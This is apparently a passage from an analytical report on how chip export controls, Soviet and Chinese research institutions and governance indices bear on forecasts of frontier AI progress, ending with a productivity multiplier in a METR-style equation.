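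Export policy towards China has also reversed. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In August it agreed to grant them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, for a 25 per cent share. A January 2026 rule required case-by-case review of such sales and capped them at half the volume sold to American customers.

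### Enforcement

Enforcing export controls requires inspectors, customs data, and allies who apply the same limits, and all three have had large gaps. Researchers at the think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that nobody can say with much confidence how much compute China has.

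Gaps in allies' rules have also weakened export controls. Rhodium Group reports that Japan and the Netherlands limited sales of chipmaking equipment but let their companies keep servicing machines already in Chinese factories. American companies had to withdraw their engineers, while their foreign competitors had to withdraw only those with American passports. Chinese factories could therefore keep improving their output on older machines.

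The US government has also been bad at keeping its plans secret. According to Rhodium Group, the press reported the limits on high-bandwidth memory six months before they took effect, and Huawei used the time to stockpile it. When plans for a control leak, the other side's C rises before it falls, while a simple model would predict almost the opposite for the first year.

The effect of export controls depends on whether the model describes the leading company or Chinese companies. In a model of the leading company, which is American, limits on chip sales to China either leave compute (C) unchanged or raise it. If factories can't meet demand, the chips that China doesn't receive go to other buyers. If the leader gained 10 per cent more compute this way, its effective compute would eventually be about a month ahead of forecast at METR's growth rates. In a model of Chinese companies, the limits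 reduce C by an amount that depends on smuggling and domestic production, although those companies have still produced capable AI models.

Export controls could reduce the total computing power in use worldwide, because the United States has spare chips but is short of electricity, while China has spare electricity but is short of chips. A chip that the controls divert to an American site without a grid connection sits idle for months, when it might have run at once in China. The controls are therefore most likely to speed up progress at the frontier if American utilities can connect the chips that stay in the country. If they can't, the controls slow China without helping the United States, and the world has less to fall back on if American progress falters.

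## The Soviet Union and China: advanced research under weak legal protections

A general index of institutions would wrongly predict that the Soviet Union was weak in every science and that China is far behind in AI. The Communist Party controlled the courts in the Soviet Union, as it does in China today, and leaders in both states could override the rights of inventors and companies. Yet Soviet scientists led the world in parts of physics and mathematics, and Chinese companies train the best AI models outside the United States. Under the same laws, Soviet engineers fell years behind in computers, the technology closest to AI.

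### Many scientists, uneven results

The Soviet research system had more scientists, engineers and institutes than any other, according to Josephson's *Scientists, the Public and the Party Under Gorbachev*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Innovation behind the Iron Curtain* reported in 1984 that for several decades the country had also spent a larger share of its national income on research than the United States had. The table gives figures that Schneider (1994) collected in *Research and Development Management* for the last decades of Soviet rule.

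| Measure | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers in research, 1965 | 542,000 | 495,000 |
| Scientists and engineers in research, 1987 | 1.65 million | 832,000 |
| The same per 10,000 workers, 1987 | 104 | 66 |
| Patents received at home, 1989 | 83,308 | 50,013 |
| Patents received abroad, 1989 | 864 | 39,663 |

The headcounts exaggerate the Soviet research effort because Soviet statisticians counted anyone with an advanced science degree or a university teaching post as a scientific worker. Schneider therefore thought it fairer to compare the Soviet total with the 4.6 million Americans in all science and engineering jobs, although many of them did no research.

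Patents are also an awkward measure of invention, because the Soviet state registered inventions without giving inventors the rights of a Western patent. Foreign patents avoid that problem, and Americans received 46 times as many of them as Soviet inventors did. But Soviet enterprises had little reason to patent abroad, so the ratio probably reflects their isolation more than how much they invented.

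Soviet results varied widely between fields. Josephson credits Soviet researchers with pioneering work in spaceflight, nuclear fusion and theoretical physics, but notes that they had won only eight Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry. A 1983 American intelligence estimate, included in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West's overall, but ahead in a few fields and as much as 15 years behind in parts of computing.

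Differences in what each field needs could explain this pattern. Mathematicians need time and good colleagues, and the émigrés who outpublished their American counterparts after 1992 had had both in the Soviet Union. Experimental scientists also depend on other industries for equipment. Pendlebury's *Physics Stands Out As Foremost Field In Soviet Science* reports that Soviet scientists described a shortage of laboratory equipment and computers as perhaps their greatest obstacle. The state could overcome such shortages for a few projects, such as rockets and nuclear weapons, by giving them priority for resources.

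A national index gives one score for each country and year, so it can't explain a 15-year gap between two fields in the same country. Frontier AI resembles computing more than mathematics, because it needs advanced chips, reliable electricity and paying customers.

### How Soviet computers fell behind

Soviet engineers started close to the frontier. Their first computer that could store its own program, the MESM, began operating in 1951, two years after the first British one. Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) describes it as the first in continental Europe.

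The gap widened when computers became a mass product. IBM, the leading American manufacturer, built more than 14,000 machines of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. The Soviet Union took about 15 years to build perhaps 3,000 machines of its most important model, the M-20, including a later version with transistors.

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs, so customers could move to a larger machine without rewriting their software. IBM had built more than 35,000 by 1970. The first Soviet attempt at such a family was the Ural-10, and Soviet factories probably never made more than 1,000 of them.

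Soviet leaders then decided to copy the System/360. Bodrova and Kalinov, in *How IBM Won*, found in declassified archives that by 1967 the leadership had accepted that its earlier measures had failed and that the gap was still growing. The government ignored the alternatives that leading scientists suggested. The date of the decision is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior Academy of Sciences official had leaked the plan about ten years earlier, whereas the official history placed the decision in December 1969, when the Soviet Union and its allies signed an agreement to build the machines together.

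The main reason to copy IBM was software, because a Soviet machine that could execute IBM's instructions could run programs that had cost IBM and its customers several billion dollars to write. The engineers adapted IBM's operating systems, but they took as long to build the copied computers, known as Ryad, as IBM had taken to build the originals. They then started copying IBM's next family, the System/370. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at between three years and more than ten, depending on the component, and predicted that it would grow.

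Copying can't have started the lag, which was already growing when the leaders chose to copy. It may have prolonged the lag, because copying can't begin until the original exists.

### Explanations for the lag

Goodman put most of the blame on the lack of competition and of demanding customers. Hundreds of American companies competed to sell computing equipment, and their customers' complaints shaped the next machines. Soviet planners assigned each factory its customers, who couldn't go elsewhere. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. One institute in Uzbekistan kept its Ryad computer in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated, and used it three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen.

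The Soviet state sometimes made its own laboratories compete. In 1950 it had the Academy of Sciences and a ministry race to build a large computer for military calculations, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*. The ministry's machine won in 1954, and the state ordered seven copies. The ministry only needed the state's approval, so it had no reason to make the machine cheap or easy to use.

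Production targets made things worse. Computer factories were judged mainly on how many central processors they made, and less on printers, storage and other equipment, so customers received computers without the parts that made them useful. Managers also avoided beating a target by much, because planners might raise it the following year.

Secrecy kept Soviet engineers from learning from each other. The CIA reported that the authorities divided up information so strictly, especially on technology with military uses, that institutes duplicated work they didn't know about. Travel restrictions kept most specialists away from Western colleagues. The scientific boycott after 1914 had similar effects, but the Soviet authorities imposed this isolation on their own scientists.

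Western governments also restricted sales of advanced equipment to communist countries through a joint committee called CoCom. Goodman thought these restrictions mattered less than Soviet rules did. Information about the System/360 was easy to get from thousands of IBM customers, and several of the Soviet Union's allies had legally bought the smaller models. Soviet industry also struggled to use the technology it obtained. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan, designed to make 120 million bits of computer memory a year. The CIA reported that the factory made fewer than 8 million bits in its first 18 months, a shortfall attributed to poor Soviet metals.

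Some of the lag came from decisions that other leaders might have made differently under the same institutions. Goodman argued that the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them, and Bodrova and Kalinov conclude that the leadership failed to see how important the industry was. A forecaster who attributed the whole lag to weak legal rights would therefore overestimate their effect.

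In the idea production function, duplicated work and poor information lower θ, while badly made and maintained machines lower C. The Soviet Union tried to make up for both with more L. Under METR's equation, this would work poorly in AI because L has so little weight.

### The prediction that China's growth would run out

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call institutions inclusive if they let most people take part in politics and business with secure rights, and extractive if they concentrate power and wealth in a few hands. Drawing on the Soviet Union, they argue that an extractive state can grow quickly for decades by moving workers from farms into factories and adopting foreign technology. To keep growing, it eventually needs new companies to replace old ones, but its rulers block any that threaten them or their allies.

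Acemoglu and Robinson expected China's growth to run out for the same reason. One of their examples was Dai Guofang, who began building a large private steelworks in Jiangsu province. In 2004 the government stopped the project and arrested him.

China's growth has slowed since 2012, from nearly 8 per cent a year to about 5 per cent. That fits the prediction, but growth usually slows as countries catch up. AI is a better test, because it is a new industry in which private Chinese companies compete close to the frontier.

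### Police contracts and innovation

The government can also be a valuable customer. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software, combining data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

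The researchers first found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. Prosperous places might have both more protests and more AI companies, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the unrest that local weather could predict, and got similar results. The purchases seem to have worked as the police intended, because weather that usually led to protests had less effect in places that had already bought more of this AI.

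They then found that two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Part of the increase was in commercial software. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts from other government departments in the same places had a smaller effect, so the gain didn't come only from government connections. The researchers found no sign that companies without contracts lost out.

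Beraja and colleagues say that most of the new products were small inventions and didn't move the technological frontier much. They also don't claim that repression is the main source of China's strength in AI.

In the working paper, Beraja and colleagues named two conditions for autocracy and innovation to support each other. The technology must strengthen the ruler, and the ruler's demand for it must lead to innovation for other uses. Facial recognition meets both, because police cameras supply data that help companies improve their commercial software.

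Soviet computers did not fully meet the first condition. The CIA attributed the lag partly to officials' fear that people would use computers against the state. Language models may or may not meet it, because they help with censorship but also give users a source of information that the state finds harder to control. Companies train them mostly on public text, so police data would help much less. The study explains how an autocracy can support one branch of AI, but it is weak evidence about the frontier models that most forecasts describe.

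### DeepSeek and the gap with American companies

DeepSeek did the most to persuade people outside China that Chinese companies were close to the frontier. It built its R1 model on V3, which it had released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training V3 on about 2,000 of Nvidia's export-compliant H800 chips, which would have cost about $5.6 million to rent for the final training run. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek spent less on research overall than American companies did.

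Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot's Kimi models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly estimates that American models were at least several months ahead in May 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject because it competes with Chinese companies, would benefit from the tighter export controls it recommends, and loses customers if free Chinese models are good enough. Its explanation of why the gap is small deserves more caution than its estimate of the gap.

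Anthropic accepts that Chinese companies have world-class researchers, but argues that they have kept up only with the help of American technology. It cites smuggled chips, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which American export law doesn't prevent. It also accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations. Anthropic doesn't show how much capability Chinese companies gained this way.

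Estimates of the compute gap are less certain than estimates of the capability gap. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These percentages compare only production, and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they buy legally, smuggle or rent abroad. Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of large AI clusters in 2025 and China had 15 per cent, but its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total.

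METR's equation gives a rough idea of the gap to expect from compute alone. This estimate assumes that American companies have five times as much compute as Chinese companies, in line with Epoch AI's shares, and that both countries' researchers are equally numerous and productive. With METR's growth rates up to 2029 and the middle of its ranges, Chinese companies would be about 18 months behind if they had to find every algorithm themselves, and about nine months behind if they could use every American algorithm immediately.

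The actual gap of about seven months is closer to the second figure. Chinese companies could be learning most of what American companies know, or they could have more compute than Epoch AI counted. Distillation would narrow the gap further. Developers may also tune models to do well on public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The calculation is too crude to rule out any of these explanations, but it counts against the idea that Chinese researchers have both been much less productive because of their institutions and had no outside help. If θ were half as high in China and its companies had to work alone, they would be about two years behind.

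### Three readings of the Chinese case

Institutions may matter less than economists have believed. China has plenty of engineers, electricity and investment, and these may be enough for advanced research. A forecaster who accepts this can leave institutions out and project C and S for each country. The main evidence against this view is the Soviet Union, where a large, well-funded scientific workforce didn't keep computers near the frontier. But this evidence isn't decisive, because the Soviet state spent much less on computers than it could have.

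A second interpretation is that particular institutions matter and general indices miss them. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely for customers and staff, as American computer companies did in the 1960s. Provinces and cities compete to attract these companies with land and subsidies, and the buyers in the facial-recognition study were many local police forces rather than one ministry. Many Chinese researchers have trained or worked abroad, although most of DeepSeek's have not. Soviet engineers could rarely do so.

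The Soviet Union and China thus had very different results in computing despite poor legal protections in both, and competition and openness are plausible reasons. China also differs from the Soviet Union in size, trade with the West and internet access, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

Chinese companies still face political risk. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, dropped out of public view for months after criticising financial regulators in 2020, and the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year. Alibaba has since become one of the main developers of open-weight models. Investors may have concluded that the government wants AI companies to succeed. Beraja and colleagues suggest that an autocrat's steady demand for AI could make developers more likely to believe a promise not to seize their profits.

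A third reading is that China is still catching up. Distance-to-frontier theory predicts that a country that is catching up will do well with institutions that would hold it back as a leader. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1, and distillation requires a better model to copy. On this reading, a forecaster can infer little from China's speed about what would happen if it took the lead.

Chinese companies also invent things, which weakens this explanation. In February 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO, a way to train models by trial and error that uses less computing power, and many other developers have adopted it. The gap has also stayed within months, whereas the Soviet gap in computers grew to years.

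### Evidence that would separate them

The readings predict different outcomes when conditions change:

| Change | Institutions matter little | Competition and openness matter | China is following |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies stop improving their models | China soon takes the lead and keeps going | China takes the lead if its companies still compete | China slows down soon after catching up |
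| China loses access to American models but keeps its chips | Little effect | Some slowdown | The gap widens |
| China's government merges its AI companies into one | Little effect | China slows down | Little effect until China reaches the frontier |

A ban on access to American models would be a useful test if China's compute stayed the same, but a tighter chip ban would be a poor one because every interpretation predicts that less compute would slow China down.

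Researchers could also look at whether American companies increasingly adopt methods that Chinese companies published first, which would mean that China is no longer only a follower. American companies' secrecy makes this hard to check, and Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private, which would hide evidence on the Chinese side too.

Comparisons within China could test how much competition matters. State-owned companies such as China Telecom also train language models, so researchers could ask whether private companies do better with similar chips and budgets. They could also compare companies the government punished between 2020 and 2022 with similar ones it left alone, although only the period before American chip controls began in October 2022 gives a clean comparison. Information may be limited, since *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026)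 found that public evidence in English is uneven on Chinese finance and on how policies work in practice.

A change in China's openness would also be informative. The press reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel. If such limits became common and Chinese companies still kept pace, contact with foreign researchers would look less important than the Soviet record suggests.

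## How institutional quality is measured, and what cross-country studies find

Economists who compare dozens of countries usually measure each country's institutions with an index that turns the opinions of business managers, academics and risk analysts into scores. A single national score can miss a lot, as China and the Soviet Union showed, partly because of how these scores are made.

### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

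The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators give more than 200 economies separate scores for voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption. The latest method, described in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), combines 35 existing sources. Fourteen are surveys of households or firms, and the other 21 come from experts at development banks, campaign groups, universities and companies that sell risk assessments.

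The World Bank's staff put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and average the answers from each source. A statistical model then treats each source as an imperfect reading of the country's true level of governance, and gives more weight to sources with smaller estimated errors. The result runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, with a standard deviation across countries of 1. The uncertainty of a country's score is

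SD = 1 / √(1 + Σ 1/σ²)

where σ² is the variance of one source's errors and the sum covers every source that rates the country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ² is 0.5 for every source. Twelve sources then give an SD of 0.2. The World Bank reports a 90 per cent interval, which extends 1.64 SDs either side of the score, or ±0.33 here. With only three sources it would be ±0.62.

These margins are small enough to tell most countries apart, since in 2024 the intervals of more than 60 per cent of country pairs did not overlap. But the margins are too wide to show most changes within a country. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), describing the previous method in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, found a statistically significant change in only 0.2 per cent of cases over one year, 3 per cent over five years and 7 per cent over ten. A forecaster who relied on these scores would therefore treat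 institutions as constant over a decade in more than nine cases out of ten.

Part of this stability comes from the method. When an organisation doesn't repeat a survey in a given year, the World Bank reuses the last result, so a sudden attack on the courts may take years to show up fully. The World Bank also warns that the indicators can't be used to evaluate particular reforms, which a forecaster would most like to know about.

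The model assumes that sources make independent mistakes. If analysts copy each other, the model wrongly treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Kaufmann and Kraay, who helped create the indicators, looked for such copying by comparing expert ratings with surveys of firms and found no clear evidence of it. Jiang and colleagues report that giving every source equal weight produces almost the same scores.

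Their 2025 revision introduced a different problem for anyone who uses the scores to explain prosperity. It dropped 27 political indicators, many because research had not firmly linked them to economic outcomes. An index that keeps the measures known to go with prosperity will tend to predict prosperity. The change made little practical difference, since the old and new versions of the two affected scores have a correlation of 0.99.

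### Expert scores for academic freedom

The Academic Freedom Index comes from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy. V-Dem's experts answer five questions about a country's universities, on freedom to research and teach, exchange between academics, independence from the state, surveillance and intimidation on campus, and academics' freedom to speak on political matters. None of the questions covers company laboratories, where most frontier AI research happens.

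V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for each question and country, at least three of whom should be citizens or permanent residents (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). Experts can differ in what they mean by words like "somewhat", so V-Dem asks them to rate descriptions of imaginary countries and encourages some of them to rate a second real one. A statistical model uses these answers to adjust for how harshly or leniently each expert rates.

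V-Dem's experts give scores without recording the facts behind them, as Maerz and Weidmann point out in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, and the adjustment can't recover those facts. V-Dem also keeps the experts' names secret to protect them. Hindsight may also bias scores for early years. V-Dem added its survey of universities around 2020, so the experts who scored Germany in the 1930s knew how the period ended. Experts can also revise past ratings, and V-Dem advises against comparing scores from different releases on its *Download the data* page.

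Academic freedom scores change more often than the World Bank's. The index's 2025 update counted 34 countries where academic freedom had clearly fallen over ten years and eight where it had risen, together nearly a quarter of those it covers. Some of the difference is due to V-Dem's looser test. It treats a change as real if the intervals for the two years don't overlap, and its standard intervals cover 68 per cent of the probability, instead of the World Bank's 90. When Kaufmann and Kraay applied 68 per cent intervals to their data, the share of significant changes between 1996 and 2023 rose from 13 per cent to a third.

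### Risk ratings for investors

International Reports, a newsletter publisher, created the *International Country Risk Guide* for investors in 1980. The PRS Group, an American company, took it over in 1992, and its analysts rate about 140 countries every month. The guide's political score has 100 points, including 12 for the safety of investments (whether the government honours contracts, pays on time and lets companies take profits out of the country) and six for law and order.

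The PRS Group's ratings are closer to what a data centre owner worries about than the academic indices are. But the PRS Group doesn't publish margins of error, so a reader can't tell whether a one-point change over ten years reflects a change in the courts or a new analyst. The World Bank also uses both the PRS Group and V-Dem among its 35 sources, so agreement among all three is weaker evidence than it seems.

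Scores like these can also affect investment directly. UNSW (2025), a University of New South Wales white paper, criticises the World Bank's indicators for time lags, biased perceptions and wide uncertainty, and says the main credit-rating agencies rely on them heavily. The white paper proposes a rival index, which gives UNSW a reason to stress the faults, and Kaufmann and Kraay say the scores are only one of many inputs to the ratings. Still, a lower rating makes borrowing more expensive for a government and often for companies in the country, so a bad score could slightly reduce compute, C, even if the score was wrong.

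### Governance and investment in Europe

The study that comes closest to linking such scores to AI is *Why is Europe lagging behind in high tech sectors?*, a European Central Bank working paper of February 2026 by Bothner, Lopez-Garcia and colleagues. They asked whether better-governed countries put a larger share of their investment into AI-intensive industries. Their data cover 25 EU countries from 2004 to 2019, and up to 2023 for some tests. Their main measure of governance is the average of four World Bank scores: rule of law, control of corruption, regulatory quality and government effectiveness. They also used measures of how easily firms can dismiss staff and how easily people can start a business.

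Their equation compares industries within each country:

investment share = a + b · governance + c · (governance × AI-intensive) + other terms

The coefficient c measures how much more strongly governance raises the share of an AI-intensive industry than that of another industry. Investment could also improve governance, so Bothner and colleagues used only the differences in governance that the origin of a country's legal system (French, German, Scandinavian, socialist or English) could predict. This works if legal history affects the mix of investment only through governance.

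For the main governance score, c is 0.97 percentage points per standard deviation. The table gives the resulting change in the seven AI-intensive industries' combined share of investment, which was about 28.5 per cent in 2021.

| Measure | One standard deviation better | Every country at the EU's best level | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance score | +5.0 points | +7.6 points | Yes |
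| Ease of dismissing staff | +1.2 points | +2.1 points | No |
| Ease of starting a business | +10.0 points | +7.0 points | Yes |

These are large effects, but "AI-intensive" is a broad label. It covers computer manufacturing, telecommunications, media, programming, finance, scientific research, and a group that includes law, accounting and engineering firms. A bank's new head office counts as investment in an AI-intensive industry. The outcome is also a share, so it can rise when other industries invest less.

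The result weakens as the tests get closer to the frontier. When Bothner and colleagues measured spending on research and development instead of investment, they found no effect of governance on AI-intensive industries. Better governance raised the share of the industry most exposed to AI by 2.3 points relative to the least exposed, but the difference was only 1.0 point when they ranked industries by AI innovation, measured by patents. They conclude that governance matters more where firms use AI than where they invent it.

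The causal claim is also fragile. Ten of the 25 countries have socialist legal origins, so much of the comparison is between formerly communist countries and the rest, and the two groups also differ in wealth, education and much else. The researchers did not control for education, and when they controlled for income per head and corporate tax, the governance effect on AI-intensive industries stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant.

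Even if the estimate is right, it implies small changes over the span of a forecast. The governance score has a standard deviation of 0.62 between countries but only 0.10 within a country over time. An improvement of 0.10 would raise the AI-intensive share by about 0.8 points, or 3 per cent of its 2021 level. If the country's compute also rose by 3 per cent, then in a model with METR's growth rates the country would reach a given level of effective compute nine or ten days earlier.

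### Governance and companies' use of AI

*Examining the Gap Between AI Use and Impact*, by the Milken Institute, an American think tank, reports a stronger link. It compares the institute's own score for each country's institutional framework with the share of businesses that had moved beyond basic uses of AI, taken from surveys by the consultancy Strand Partners and Amazon Web Services. The correlation was 0.85, so the institutional scores accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in these shares. About one firm in five in Belgium, Ireland and Britain had moved beyond basic uses, compared with about one in ten in Greece and Poland.

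The comparison covers about 18 countries. If they were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.64 and 0.94. A bigger problem is that the regression has only one explanatory variable. Belgium is richer than Greece and has larger firms, which could explain both its better institutions and its more advanced AI use. The institute also found that access to finance was strongly associated with the share of firms using AI.

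Neither study measures what we would need to know to forecast progress at the frontier. A Belgian company that adds a chatbot to its accounting system is using a model somebody else trained. Its subscription helps pay for the next model, but AI companies sell worldwide, so adoption in any one European country has little effect on their revenue.

### Do good institutions make countries rich?

Economists have argued for 25 years about whether national scores can show cause and effect. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson started the modern debate in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001). Because rich countries can afford better courts, the three economists needed a factor that had affected institutions long ago but had no other effect on income today. They chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies.

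Where Europeans survived, the researchers argued, many settled and demanded laws that protected their own property. Where disease killed them, colonial powers set up small regimes to extract gold, crops or labour, and later governments kept much of that system. The diseases were mainly malaria and yellow fever, to which local adults had a good deal of immunity, so the researchers assumed that the diseases affected today's incomes only through institutions.

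"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" found that, in a sample of 64 former colonies, those where European settlers had died at higher rates had weaker protection against expropriation in 1985–1995, as scored in the *International Country Risk Guide*. It estimated that giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could eventually make it as much as seven times as rich.

David Albouy published a critique of the death rates in 2012. Only 28 of the 64 countries had rates from within their own borders. The researchers had given each of the others the rate of a country they judged similar. They had also mixed the deaths of soldiers in barracks with those of soldiers on campaign, who died much more often, and had more often used campaign figures for places that now have worse institutions. When Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between death rates and institutions became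 too weak to support the conclusion.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied in the same journal that Albouy had discarded almost 60 per cent of their sample, including all of Latin America, although historians have plenty of evidence on European deaths there. They also found that Albouy had classified campaigns inconsistently. When they limited the influence of extremely high death rates, their result became stronger. The reply is persuasive on the discarded data, but the historical record is too thin for a precise estimate.

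In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Edward Glaeser and three co-authors objected that settlers brought their education as well as their laws, so even perfect data on settler deaths couldn't separate the effects of the two. They found that education predicted growth better than constraints on government did. They also argued that poor countries often escape poverty under dictators who choose good policies, and improve their political institutions later. South Korea, for example, grew quickly under military rule before it became a democracy.

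Glaeser and colleagues also criticised the indices. A score for expropriation risk measures whether a government has been seizing property, which may depend on who is in power, rather than whether any rule prevents seizure. In the mid-1980s the *International Country Risk Guide* gave high marks to both Singapore and the Soviet Union, although neither constrained its rulers much.

This objection matters for an AI forecast. If a score reflects a ruler's current choices, it should be grouped with the fast policies, and it is a poor guide to how a government will treat AI companies after a change of leader. If education explains the results, the forecaster should change the number of researchers, L, not research productivity, θ.

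The European study faces the same difficulty, because legal history could affect investment through schools, banks or trade as easily as through the quality of government. Three of the four economists who wrote *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* had earlier helped to develop the classification of legal origins that Bothner and colleagues use.

Even if Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson are entirely right, income differences that built up over centuries are weak evidence about how fast the leading country invents.

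### Too few countries at the frontier

A cross-country regression on frontier AI progress would need many countries that produce frontier models. But American companies lead, Chinese companies trail by some months, and companies elsewhere are mostly further behind.

With only two countries, a straight line relating institutional quality to AI capability fits perfectly, whether or not one affects the other. The same is true of population, national income or access to chips. Adding countries reduces this problem only slowly. The table gives the smallest correlation that would pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance. The right-hand column gives the threshold when three other factors, such as income, population and access to chips, are held constant.

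| Countries compared | No other factors | Three other factors held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 | Impossible |
| 5 | 0.88 | Impossible |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 18 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

With eight countries, institutional quality would need a correlation of 0.88 with frontier output, after controlling for the other factors, to be statistically significant. Few relationships in economics are that strong, so a study would probably find no significant effect even if institutions matter a lot. If it did find one, chance would probably have exaggerated its size.

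The choice of countries also biases the answer. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares AI policy in eight jurisdictions, which were chosen for their variety, and states that the set is not representative. It scores the rules as written and does not estimate their results. A researcher who picked countries because they already had strong AI companies would miss countries that failed for institutional reasons.

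Counting papers instead of frontier models gives researchers more data but addresses the question less directly. Papers are also concentrated in a few countries. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) studied about 494,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and found that six countries had produced 60 per cent of them. Countries also tended to move into topics close to those they already worked on. Today's specialisms therefore depend partly on choices made decades ago under different rules, which a regression on today's institutional scores would miss.

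More years of data don't solve the problem either. About 97 per cent of the variation in the European study's governance score is between countries, so ten years of data on the United States are little more useful than one. A researcher could compare companies instead, but all the companies in a country share its national laws. Comparisons within a country work only for rules that vary there, such as American states' laws on non-competes, and not for national rules such as chip export controls or the H-1B limit.

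## Three ways to put institutions into an AI forecast, and what each changes

Forecasters can't use cross-country regressions to estimate how much institutions matter at the frontier, so they have to use studies of single rules. They then have to decide which number in the model each rule should change. They can apply a multiplier to research productivity, θ, or project researchers and compute separately for each country. The most detailed option is to write a particular rule into the model and simulate what companies would do under it.

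### What deserves a place in the model

A forecaster should add a factor only if it passes three tests. It must be likely to change during the forecast period, because a measured growth rate already includes the effect of anything that stays the same. Someone must be able to measure it without looking at AI progress. And it must have an effect that the projected paths of researchers (L) and compute (C) leave out.

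| Factor | Likely to change within three years? | Measurable? | Missing from L and C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank score for the rule of law | Rarely | Yes, with wide margins | Partly |
| California's refusal to enforce non-competes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Months needed to connect a data centre | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the forecaster projected C |
| How much AI companies publish | Yes | Poorly | Yes |
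| A compulsory wait before a company uses a new model in its own research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California's rule probably matters a good deal, but it fails the first test. Connection times are harder to judge, because a projection of C that starts from data centres already under construction includes most of the delays, while one that starts from companies' spending plans may not.

Only the compulsory wait, the narrowest item in the table, passes all three tests. Broad qualities such as the rule of law tend to fail because they change slowly and affect many things at once, including investment in chips.

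### Counting the same effect twice

Good institutions attract investment, so part of their effect already shows up in C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reform raises a country's compute by 20 per cent and θ by 5 per cent. The exponent on compute, ζ, is about 0.69 in the middle of METR's ranges, so the extra compute raises research output by 13 per cent. The rise in θ brings the total to 19 per cent, and a good study of the reform would report that figure. If a forecaster enters 19 per cent as the rise in θ and also uses the country's higher path for compute, the compute gain is counted twice and research output in the model rises by 35 per cent.

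A forecaster can put the whole measured effect of institutions into θ and leave L and C on their old paths, or split the effect among the three terms. Adding an institutions index beside observed compute mixes the two methods and can overstate the effect. Mixing them can also understate it. For stricter non-competes, a forecaster who raised L and C to match companies' extra research spending, but cut θ only by the fall in patents, would understate the harm.

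Double counting can also come from the starting date, because a model fitted to recent growth in the software level, S, already includes the effect of American courts. Multiplying θ by a high score for those courts counts that effect twice. Any multiplier should therefore equal 1 on the calibration date and change only when conditions do.

### A multiplier on research productivity

The cheapest way to include institutions is to put a multiplier, m, in front of METR's equation:

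S′ = m · (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

With m at 1, the equation gives METR's published forecast. To see what another value does to the dates, assume that S is on a steady path and that the share of research tasks done by AI, f, stays constant. Because a change in θ has a level effect, it eventually shifts the natural logarithm of S by ln m / β. On the same path, the logarithm of S grows by (α·gL + ζ·gC)/β a year, where gL and gC are the logarithms of the yearly growth factors of researchers and compute. Dividing the shift by the growth rate gives the number of years gained or lost:

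shift in years = ln m / (α·gL + ζ·gC)

β has cancelled out. If improvements get harder to find quickly, a better θ adds less to S, but S also grows more slowly, so the gain is worth the same number of months. This is convenient, because β is one of the two parameters that most affect METR's forecast.

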